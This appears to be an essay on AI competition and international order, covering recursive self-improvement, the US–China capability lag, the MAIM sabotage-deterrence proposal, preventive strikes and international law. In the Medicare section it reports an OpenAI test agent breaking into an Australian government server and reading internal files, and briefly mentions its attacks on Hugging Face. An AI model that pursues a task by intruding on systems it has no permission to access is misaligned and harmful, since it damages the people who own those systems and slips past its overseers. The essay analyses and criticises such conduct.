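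In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into faster AI research, so a lead in them could compound while a lead in broad ones grew slowly. They expect such progress to be concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A lead in producing tanks or running factories might therefore grow slowly, but a lead in computer security could grow faster because it also depends largely on software. A state might gain a dangerous lead in breaking into networks well before it had one in anything else.

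The equation also keeps p constant, but Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are more likely. In one of their examples, a system needs two processes, and AI can improve only one. If both use the same amount of resources at first, reducing the improvable one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. The other would still need as much as before, so the lead would grow quickly and then stall.

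The last simplification concerns the rival. A real rival can copy the leader, which shortens the lag, or lose access to chips, which lengthens it. The leader can also slow down for its own reasons. The three paths show what would happen if neither government did anything about the other.

### The evidence of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. This was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

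Open-weight models are a fair proxy for Chinese ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk of a closing gap, and that all such models in the preceding year came from China. The proxy is imperfect because a Chinese company may have a better unpublished model.

We cannot tell from the lag in months which of the three paths we are on, because the rival is four months behind on all of them. The gap in points is more useful because the index behaves roughly like a logarithm of capability, so the gap would stay constant if p = 1, shrink if p were lower and widen if p were higher. The gap went from 7 points to 8, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site that summarised Epoch's analysis, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 for the later figure. These figures are consistent with either a constant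 lead or the first months of an accelerating one.

Other measures give a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on its test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. In June 2026 the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4 months is the time the follower took to reach a point the leader had already passed. If progress is accelerating, what matters is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which this figure does not measure. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could do many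 of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. A follower that stays behind on the index may therefore still be good enough for much of the work that earns revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration matches p above 1: progress must speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. They applied it to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The calculation has three parts:

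1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to research. They therefore put the return to research effort at 1.
2. When efficiency multiplies by about 2.7, capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

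The estimate of the actual figure covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. Anthropic's best models have gained about 16 points since then, and its engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it would need. The fourfold figure is very probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop falls short.

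Two things make it less safe. The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the feedback has been getting stronger. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out revenue. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within firms, but they do not estimate how much this second loop adds.

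If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, growing inputs must account for much of the steady progress of recent years. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that better algorithms help mainly at large scale, so a leader who stopped adding computing power would eventually stagnate, however clever its algorithms were. This makes chips the most important resource in the competition, which explains why Washington guards them and why Beijing wants its own. For now, a government can therefore influence the size of the lead. It would have much less influence if AI research began to sustain itself on the chips already installed.

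### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these lags compare released models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Epoch's caveat that closed developers keep advanced models unpublished, so the true lag may exceed four months. A developer may hold a model back for months to test it or to use it for its own research, and the research use would make a lead compound. Chinese developers can do the same. No government can therefore observe the objective balance from outside, and the leader's own government may not know it either, since private firms own the models.

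The subjective balance can nonetheless drive policy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China a reason to keep trying, whether or not it is correct. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. By then the belief had helped to build support for a large American programme, which the Soviet Union set out to match.

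States cannot observe a rival's AI progress as directly as they can observe its weapons by satellite. Satellites can find a large data centre, and customs records give some information about chips, but neither shows how good a model is or how much of the research AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need from AI companies, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency and how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI. They found no data on spending on running AI. If these nine specialists cannot establish whether p is above 1, a foreign intelligence service will also struggle, and will be inclined to assume the worst.

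Publishing such figures would help both the economists and the balance of power. But the leader has reasons to refuse. Publishing would reveal commercial secrets for little benefit if p is below 1, and would show the rival that it is running out of time if p is above 1.

### Does balancing drive the race?

Woodrow Wilson called the balance of power "the great game, now for ever discredited", and blamed it for the First World War. A similar charge about AI is that balancing drives the race, as it did when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and so works against the institution's purpose. Chip controls give this charge some support. The United States restricted China's access to chips because it feared Chinese AI, and Chinese firms responded by working harder on their own chips.

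The case gets much stronger if p is above 1. After some date, the rival can then no longer catch up, but it does not know when that date is. The leader knows that its lead is about to become far more valuable. Both therefore feel the most pressure to hurry and skip tests when a mistake would be most dangerous. They also have a reason to hand more of the research to AI, which strengthens the feedback they fear.

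A defender of the balance can reply that one state may lead as long as it cannot dictate to the rest. If p is 1 or less, a state four months behind today will be no worse off in relative terms in five years, so it need not gamble on overtaking the leader. The leader also has room for caution, because with a four-month doubling time, pausing for two months to test its systems would reduce its advantage from 2 to about 1.4 and still leave it in front. Rough equality can also make limits easier to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on atomic control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. They signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up and neither had to accept permanent weakness.

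This reply is sound only as long as feedback stays below the threshold and governments believe that it does. The first condition probably holds in late 2026. The second is doubtful, because governments have little evidence and some AI companies tell them that a self-improving system is only a few years away. The reply also concerns states, but firms usually decide whether to pause. An American company that stopped for two months might keep its lead over every Chinese competitor but lose it to another American one.

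Even a stable balance would protect states mainly from domination. Two equal powers can each build an AI system that they cannot control, and neither is safer because the other has one too. Adversarial balancing protects against this danger no better than deterrence does. Associational balancing could help if both powers held back from building systems that neither knew how to control, but each would need to know that the other was holding back.

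## Could war, or the threat of it, hold AI development back?

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop an AI project could try to wreck it. The threat of this might restrain both reckless projects, which risk loss of control, and projects aimed at domination. But it works only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it seriously without starting a larger war. In late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing can be confident that it could do both, and past attacks on weapons programmes mostly delayed them.

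### Why Bull counted war as an institution

Bull (1977), in *War and International Order*, distinguished killing in war from murder by its "vicarious and official character": the soldier acts for a state, which is responsible for what he does.

European states took centuries to establish that only they could use violence legitimately. Nobles had once waged private wars and trading companies had kept armies, but people who fought without a state's authority came to count as rebels, bandits or pirates. Other rules limited war between states. A state needed a cause that others could recognise, such as self-defence. The laws of war protected prisoners and civilians. The law of neutrality helped stop wars from spreading by letting other states stay out if they favoured neither side.

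Bull saw war as both a danger to international society and one of its tools. Unlimited war would dissolve that society, so states made rules to limit it. But war has also enforced rules, checked would-be conquerors, and brought about changes that no legislature could make for states. In 1961, for example, India took Goa from Portugal by force. Western governments called this a breach of the United Nations Charter, while many newly independent states thought the law should no longer protect colonial rule.

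By the 1970s nuclear weapons had made all-out war between the great powers useless for nearly any purpose. States still fought limited wars, in which each side seeks less than the other's destruction and holds back some of its weapons. In the Korean War (1950–1953) the United States used no nuclear weapons and kept its bombing campaign out of China. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots, and the US government kept quiet about it because publicity would have created pressure to retaliate. These limits were unwritten. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres would have to stay limited in the same way, or it might escalate into a war that left the attacker with little to protect.

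### Deterrence and the balance of power

In Bull's account, one state deters a second if it threatens to inflict a loss, if the second might otherwise have acted, and if the second holds back because it believes the first is able and willing to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence is mutual when each of two powers holds back from attacking because it fears the other's retaliation.

Bull distinguished deterrence from the balance of power, partly because states with very unequal arsenals can deter each other. Another reason is that a balance depends mainly on actual strength, whereas deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so a successful bluff deters as well as a real weapon. Their purposes also differ, since mutual deterrence is meant to prevent nuclear war, while states have often gone to war to preserve the balance of power.

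He also thought that new technology could upset mutual deterrence if one side learned to defend its cities or to destroy the other's weapons before they could be used. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that advanced AI could do both, by making missile defences able to stop every missile or by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) devised them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear alone might make a government quicker to launch in a crisis.

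### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI development comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. The argument goes as follows:

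1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, perhaps by disabling their nuclear deterrents.
2. If that state lost control of its AI, it would endanger everybody. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
3. They are able to stop it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
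4. Each state knows this, expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and so does not make one.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. A recursion is the extreme case of a compounding lead. If it made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

States would respond in stages, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and then physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. The last stage is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but that governments must maintain it. They want each side to make the stages known in advance, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified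 and accept inspections. The result would be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while states work out something better.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in one respect. Under mutual assured destruction, cities are exposed but enough weapons would survive an attack, for instance on submarines, that neither side gains by striking early. MAIM exposes the AI projects themselves. A government that expects to lose its project has a reason to wreck its rival's first, particularly if it needs its own AI to carry out the cyberattack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation, and concludes that it does not need a secure second strike. It may not, but if MAIM works so differently from nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is hardly evidence that it would be stable.

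### Would the threat work?

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. His main objection is to the threshold, fully automated research, which is so close to superintelligence that a rival might have no time to react once such research began. Developers will also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A rival can't easily separate dangerous work from ordinary work either, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

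Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But everybody notices when a grid fails, while the automation of research happens gradually inside a company. Even the economists who tried to measure how that automation feeds back into progress lacked the figures they needed.

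In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals who cannot reliably observe each other's progress may strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspection. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a threshold if it needs inspectors to detect the crossing. His objection is stronger against the first agreement than against later ones, though ordinary espionage may reveal enough to start negotiations. How states could verify an agreement is a question for arms control law.

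Some simple algebra shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Let G be what a state gains, compared with holding back, if its bid for dominance succeeds. Let C be what it loses, again compared with holding back, if sabotage defeats the bid, and let s be the probability of that. A state that cares only about the average outcome will hold back if

sC > (1 − s)G, that is, if s > G/(G + C).

If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter a state. Abecassis doubts that it could, because developers can restore a saved version of a model and spread their work over many sites. He concedes that cautious leaders might hold back at lower odds. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, raise a more serious problem for MAIM. A state whose project is sabotaged loses no more than it would by giving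 the project up. C, the added loss from sabotage, is then close to zero, and no probability short of certainty would deter the state.

Hendrycks and Khoja in effect reply that C is larger, because a state that persists must pay to harden its data centres and will face harsher measures at each stage. This is a fair answer, but those measures eventually reach beyond AI. The threat is then to punish the rival rather than to deny it its project, which is more dangerous because the rival has more reason to retaliate.

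Critics also doubt that a government would carry out the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether leaders would see the danger early enough to take such aggressive measures. Rendall and colleagues think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington risked nuclear war over missiles that could have shifted the strategic balance. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could produce a similar crisis, so the threat is least credible early on, when acting on it would be safest. Competition over AI also makes war more likely over Taiwan, which manufactures a large share of the world's advanced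 chips.

### Does a shared catastrophe deter?

The prospect of losing control might seem to deter both sides without any sabotage. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a mathematical model of a race that has already begun, reaches the opposite conclusion. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability q, whoever builds it, and that the catastrophe costs each state D. If all goes well, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is smaller. The expected results for one state are:

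- if it deploys first, (1 − q)W − qD;
- if its rival deploys first, (1 − q)L − qD.

The advantage of going first is the difference between the two, (1 − q)(W − L). D cancels out, so a greater catastrophe gives neither side more reason to wait. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state can normally expect to avoid destruction if it does not attack.

The result depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, lets both players choose before the race begins. Mutual restraint is then stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. If sabotage were reliable, it would move the world closer to that model, because a state that could stop its rival would no longer lose by waiting. This is probably the best argument for MAIM. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing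 the winner's prize, which brings W and L closer together.

### Restraint and resilience

Several researchers have since looked for ways to make preventive war less tempting. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would lose little by breaking a public promise compared with what it could gain, and the officials who made the promise may be out of office when it matters. Stronger measures would limit what American AI systems can do or who may use them. These would not fully reassure a government that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but real governments are uncertain about both, so partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from war. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, assert that states cannot trust a rival with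 superintelligence. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by their colleague Mazarr, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, under which fortified data centres are a provocation. It makes a first strike less useful and a false alarm less dangerous, but it also protects a reckless project from anyone who wants to stop it. A government should therefore prefer resilience if it mainly fears a surprise attack, but it has more reason to want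 AI projects left vulnerable if it mainly fears loss of control over AI.

### How much time has preventive force bought?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had begun to operate. Defenders of the raid credit it with keeping the bomb from Saddam Hussein. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, argues in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a determined, secret weapons programme, which it had not had before.

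Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Obama administration officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who studied inspectors' reports, replied in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown in the same period. According to MIRI's essay, the worm affected only 11 per cent of the vulnerable centrifuges.

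In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and the United States bombed three of its main sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to the programme at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again.

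In each case the attackers damaged equipment but left most of the knowledge intact, and after two of the attacks the programme became harder to monitor. An AI programme could in some ways recover more easily, because engineers can copy a trained model to another site, though not the chips that run it. Yet a short delay matters more in AI. Six months is a short time for a nuclear programme, but it is longer than the average four-month lag between the best closed and open models in 2026. A successful strike might put the side that is behind in the lead, which makes the strike more tempting and the leader more nervous.

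Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether a state would attack the main AI programme of a nuclear power.

### Data centres in the war of 2026

In the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The United States and Israel also hit data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle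 East war*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Bloomberg report.

It is less clear whether Iran aimed at Amazon. The experts in UNN's summary thought the strikes were deliberate because Amazon has a contract to supply Israel's government, including its army, with AI services. In *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), Tom's Hardware could not say for certain whether the strikes were deliberate.

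Accounts of the immediate effect also differ. AP described the disruption as localised and limited, partly because Amazon designs its services so that other sites can take over. In *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*, NDTV blamed the outages for closing the Emirati stock market for two days and stranding tens of thousands of air passengers. AP's account seems safer to rely on, since a regional war can close markets and airports even without a computer failure.

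The physical damage lasted much longer than first reports suggested. Amazon said in early March that recovery in the Emirates was progressing. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) found sites in the Emirates and Bahrain still offline, and Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that Amazon could not restart several of them. Amazon gave no date for recovery, and the Emirates was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

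These attacks confirm one premise of MAIM, that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, but they are much weaker evidence on whether force can hold AI development back. The Amazon sites provided general cloud services, and none of these reports mentions a frontier model being trained there. Talk of moving underground also suggests that attacks encourage the fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, predicts that data centres serving military AI will become plausible targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. It adds that an adversary could instead stir up local opposition to data centres and the power projects that supply them.

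### Force against the law

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. A company that trains a model on its own country's territory is not attacking anyone, and few lawyers would call the possibility that the model might make that country dominant in a year or two an imminent danger. In June 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, with the United States voting in favour.

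This is the kind of case in which, as Bull conceded, states break the law to preserve the balance of power. A state can become dangerously strong without wronging anybody, so its neighbours may have a policy reason to attack it but no legal one. Hendrycks and Khoja try to remove this conflict between law and policy by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and that may well happen. But if suspicion of a rival's research were enough to justify force, any state could claim the right to bomb a competitor's laboratories.

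Deterrence under MAIM requires each side to announce what it would do, but a public warning of strikes on data centres might itself breach the ban on threats. Governments that want to avoid this problem will prefer vague warnings and secret operations, which also attract less retaliation.

### Is unattributed sabotage war?

Secret cyber operations do not fit Bull's definition of war well. Stealing a model or sabotaging its training is not violence in the ordinary sense. Stuxnet came closer because it broke machines, but no state has taken responsibility for it, so it lacked the official character that, for Bull, separates war from crime. The rules that made war an institution also depend on knowing who is fighting. Otherwise, nobody can judge a state's cause or hold it to the laws of war, and a third country cannot be sure it is staying neutral.

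Hendrycks and Khoja do not think this secrecy matters for deterrence, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. But a developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and start again, or blame an ordinary fault on a rival and retaliate. Secrecy can still help limit a conflict if both governments know what is happening and choose not to say so, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when Soviet pilots fought in Korea. They had an unspoken rule about how far to go, which is something like an institution in Bull's sense. The United States and China would need to reach a similar understanding about each other's AI laboratories without being able to admit what it covered.

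## Can international law bind states that build frontier AI?

International law can bind states that build frontier AI only to rules they accept, and so far they have accepted none that limits the training of an AI system. Existing treaties and resolutions mostly deal with how people use AI. Australia got little help from the general law on what states owe one another after an American company's AI agent broke into a government server there. A treaty limiting training might work for a few years, because frontier developers need large numbers of chips that inspectors could count. But better algorithms would steadily reduce the number of chips a cheat had to hide.

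### What law does for order

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull gave international law three functions. It states the constitutional principle of a society of sovereign states, sets out the rules of coexistence, and helps secure compliance with that principle, those rules, and the rules of cooperation. Bull did not think law was sufficient for order, or strictly necessary for it, since morality or religion might in principle perform the same functions.

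The first function already matters for AI. In a society of sovereign states, OpenAI answers to the United States and DeepSeek to China, so a treaty would normally apply to either company only through its government. The second function has a gap, because no rule of coexistence specifies what a government must require of the AI laboratories on its territory.

States obey most international law even though no world police force makes them. Wilson (2009) sets out Bull's reasons in *The English School's approach to international law*. Governments follow some rules from habit, others because they value the conduct for its own sake, and sometimes because a stronger power forces them. They keep many agreements because they expect the other side to do the same, and they don't want a reputation for breaking the law. Bull thought international law mattered because states "so often judge it in their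 interests to conform to it", and he did not claim that they sacrifice their interests to it. Charles Manning, an older member of the school, put more weight on peer pressure and pictured each state acting before a "cloud of witnesses" whose expectations it tries to meet.

Reciprocity works badly if one breach could give a state a lasting advantage, as a compounding lead in AI might. This is one reason Bull tied law so closely to the balance of power. As Wilson explains, self-help can uphold the law only if victims have the power and the will to defend at least some of their rights. Law also depends on diplomacy, through which states negotiate rules and settle disputes about them.

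### Which existing rules limit development?

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard law, such as treaties and statutes, from soft law, such as recommendations and codes of conduct. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that intergovernmental work on AI has mainly produced soft law. Companies and campaigners attend many of the meetings, but states make the decisions.

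**The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence** is the main attempt at a binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it enters into force about three months after five have done so, including at least three Council members.

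Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the exemptions cover most of what matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though other international law still applies to them. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore train a system of any size without coming under the convention.

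**General Assembly resolutions** do not bind states, however many support them. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and in July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. The American text covered only non-military AI, and neither resolution set a limit on training.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's parties decide by consensus. When Tallberg and colleagues wrote, the parties had agreed only on a preliminary working definition of such weapons. Later in 2023, the parties instructed a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without settling whether it would be binding. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted in the General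 Assembly for completing this work with a view to negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against. The convention's review conference in November 2026 was to consider the group's report. Even a binding protocol would regulate only weapons, not the training of general-purpose models.

The strictest law that reaches frontier developers is a regional one, the European Union's AI Act. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and report serious incidents, if the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Regulators can fine the company or keep the model off the European market. They have much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own use in California, and the Act does not limit the size of training runs.

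Older treaties forbid some harms that people might do with AI. For example, a state that used a model to develop a biological weapon would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. None of these treaties limits the development of frontier AI itself.

### The Medicare breach

Tallberg and colleagues point out that states can also reinterpret existing law to cover a new technology. An incident in Australia shows how far such reinterpretation might extend.

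Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it tried a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

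OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for tips about security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident only nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

### Was the United States responsible?

The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for a wrong. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, codified it in a set of articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often follow them. To make a claim against the United States, Australia would have to show that the conduct was attributable to the United States and that it breached an obligation owed to Australia.

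A state answers for its own agencies and for anyone to whom it has given governmental powers, but OpenAI is a private company that was testing its own product. A state also answers for private persons who act on its instructions or under its control, but the International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, yet the court did not attribute their abuses to it because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. Regulating a company or buying its products involves far less control than the United States had over the Contras. A state can also adopt private conduct as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy, but the United States has not endorsed the Medicare breach.

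The breach is therefore almost certainly not attributable to the United States. The agent's autonomy makes little difference, since an AI agent is not a legal person and OpenAI was running it. The answer could change if a government agency ordered such a test and controlled how the company carried it out.

The United States might still be responsible for its own failure to prevent the breach. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for not using "due diligence" to stop private shipbuilders from supplying warships to the Confederacy. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors. The court could not establish who had laid them, but concluded that Albania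 must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

The main obstacle to applying this rule to the Medicare breach is showing that the American government knew of it. OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, and nothing suggests that the government knew earlier. The government would find it harder to plead ignorance after a later incident, because OpenAI's agents also attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Due diligence would then plausibly require the United States to make developers contain their agents during tests, record what the agents do online and report intrusions quickly, so that it could warn the affected government.

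Australia's claim would face other difficulties. Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for computer networks or only a voluntary norm, and whether merely entering a foreign server violates sovereignty. The classic cases involved serious damage, whereas Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the direct implications of this breach minor. Australia also could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without US consent.

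### What Australia did

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia is not known to have made a legal claim against the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia did join more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

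Australia's main response was domestic. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce was to consider whether anyone had broken Australian law. But the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose full report it has not released. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and a suggested offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

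Australian ministers spoke of mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it. Legislation is due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion.

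OpenAI's test fell outside international law because the company owed Australia no duty under any treaty. Domestic law can fill only part of this gap. An Australian regulator can penalise a company that does business in Australia, but it cannot inspect a test in California unless the company or the American government cooperates.

A narrow treaty could help governments learn sooner what has gone wrong with an AI system, though it would not restrain development. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. A similar treaty on AI could require the United States to warn Australia as soon as an American developer discovered an intrusion.

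### A treaty that limits training

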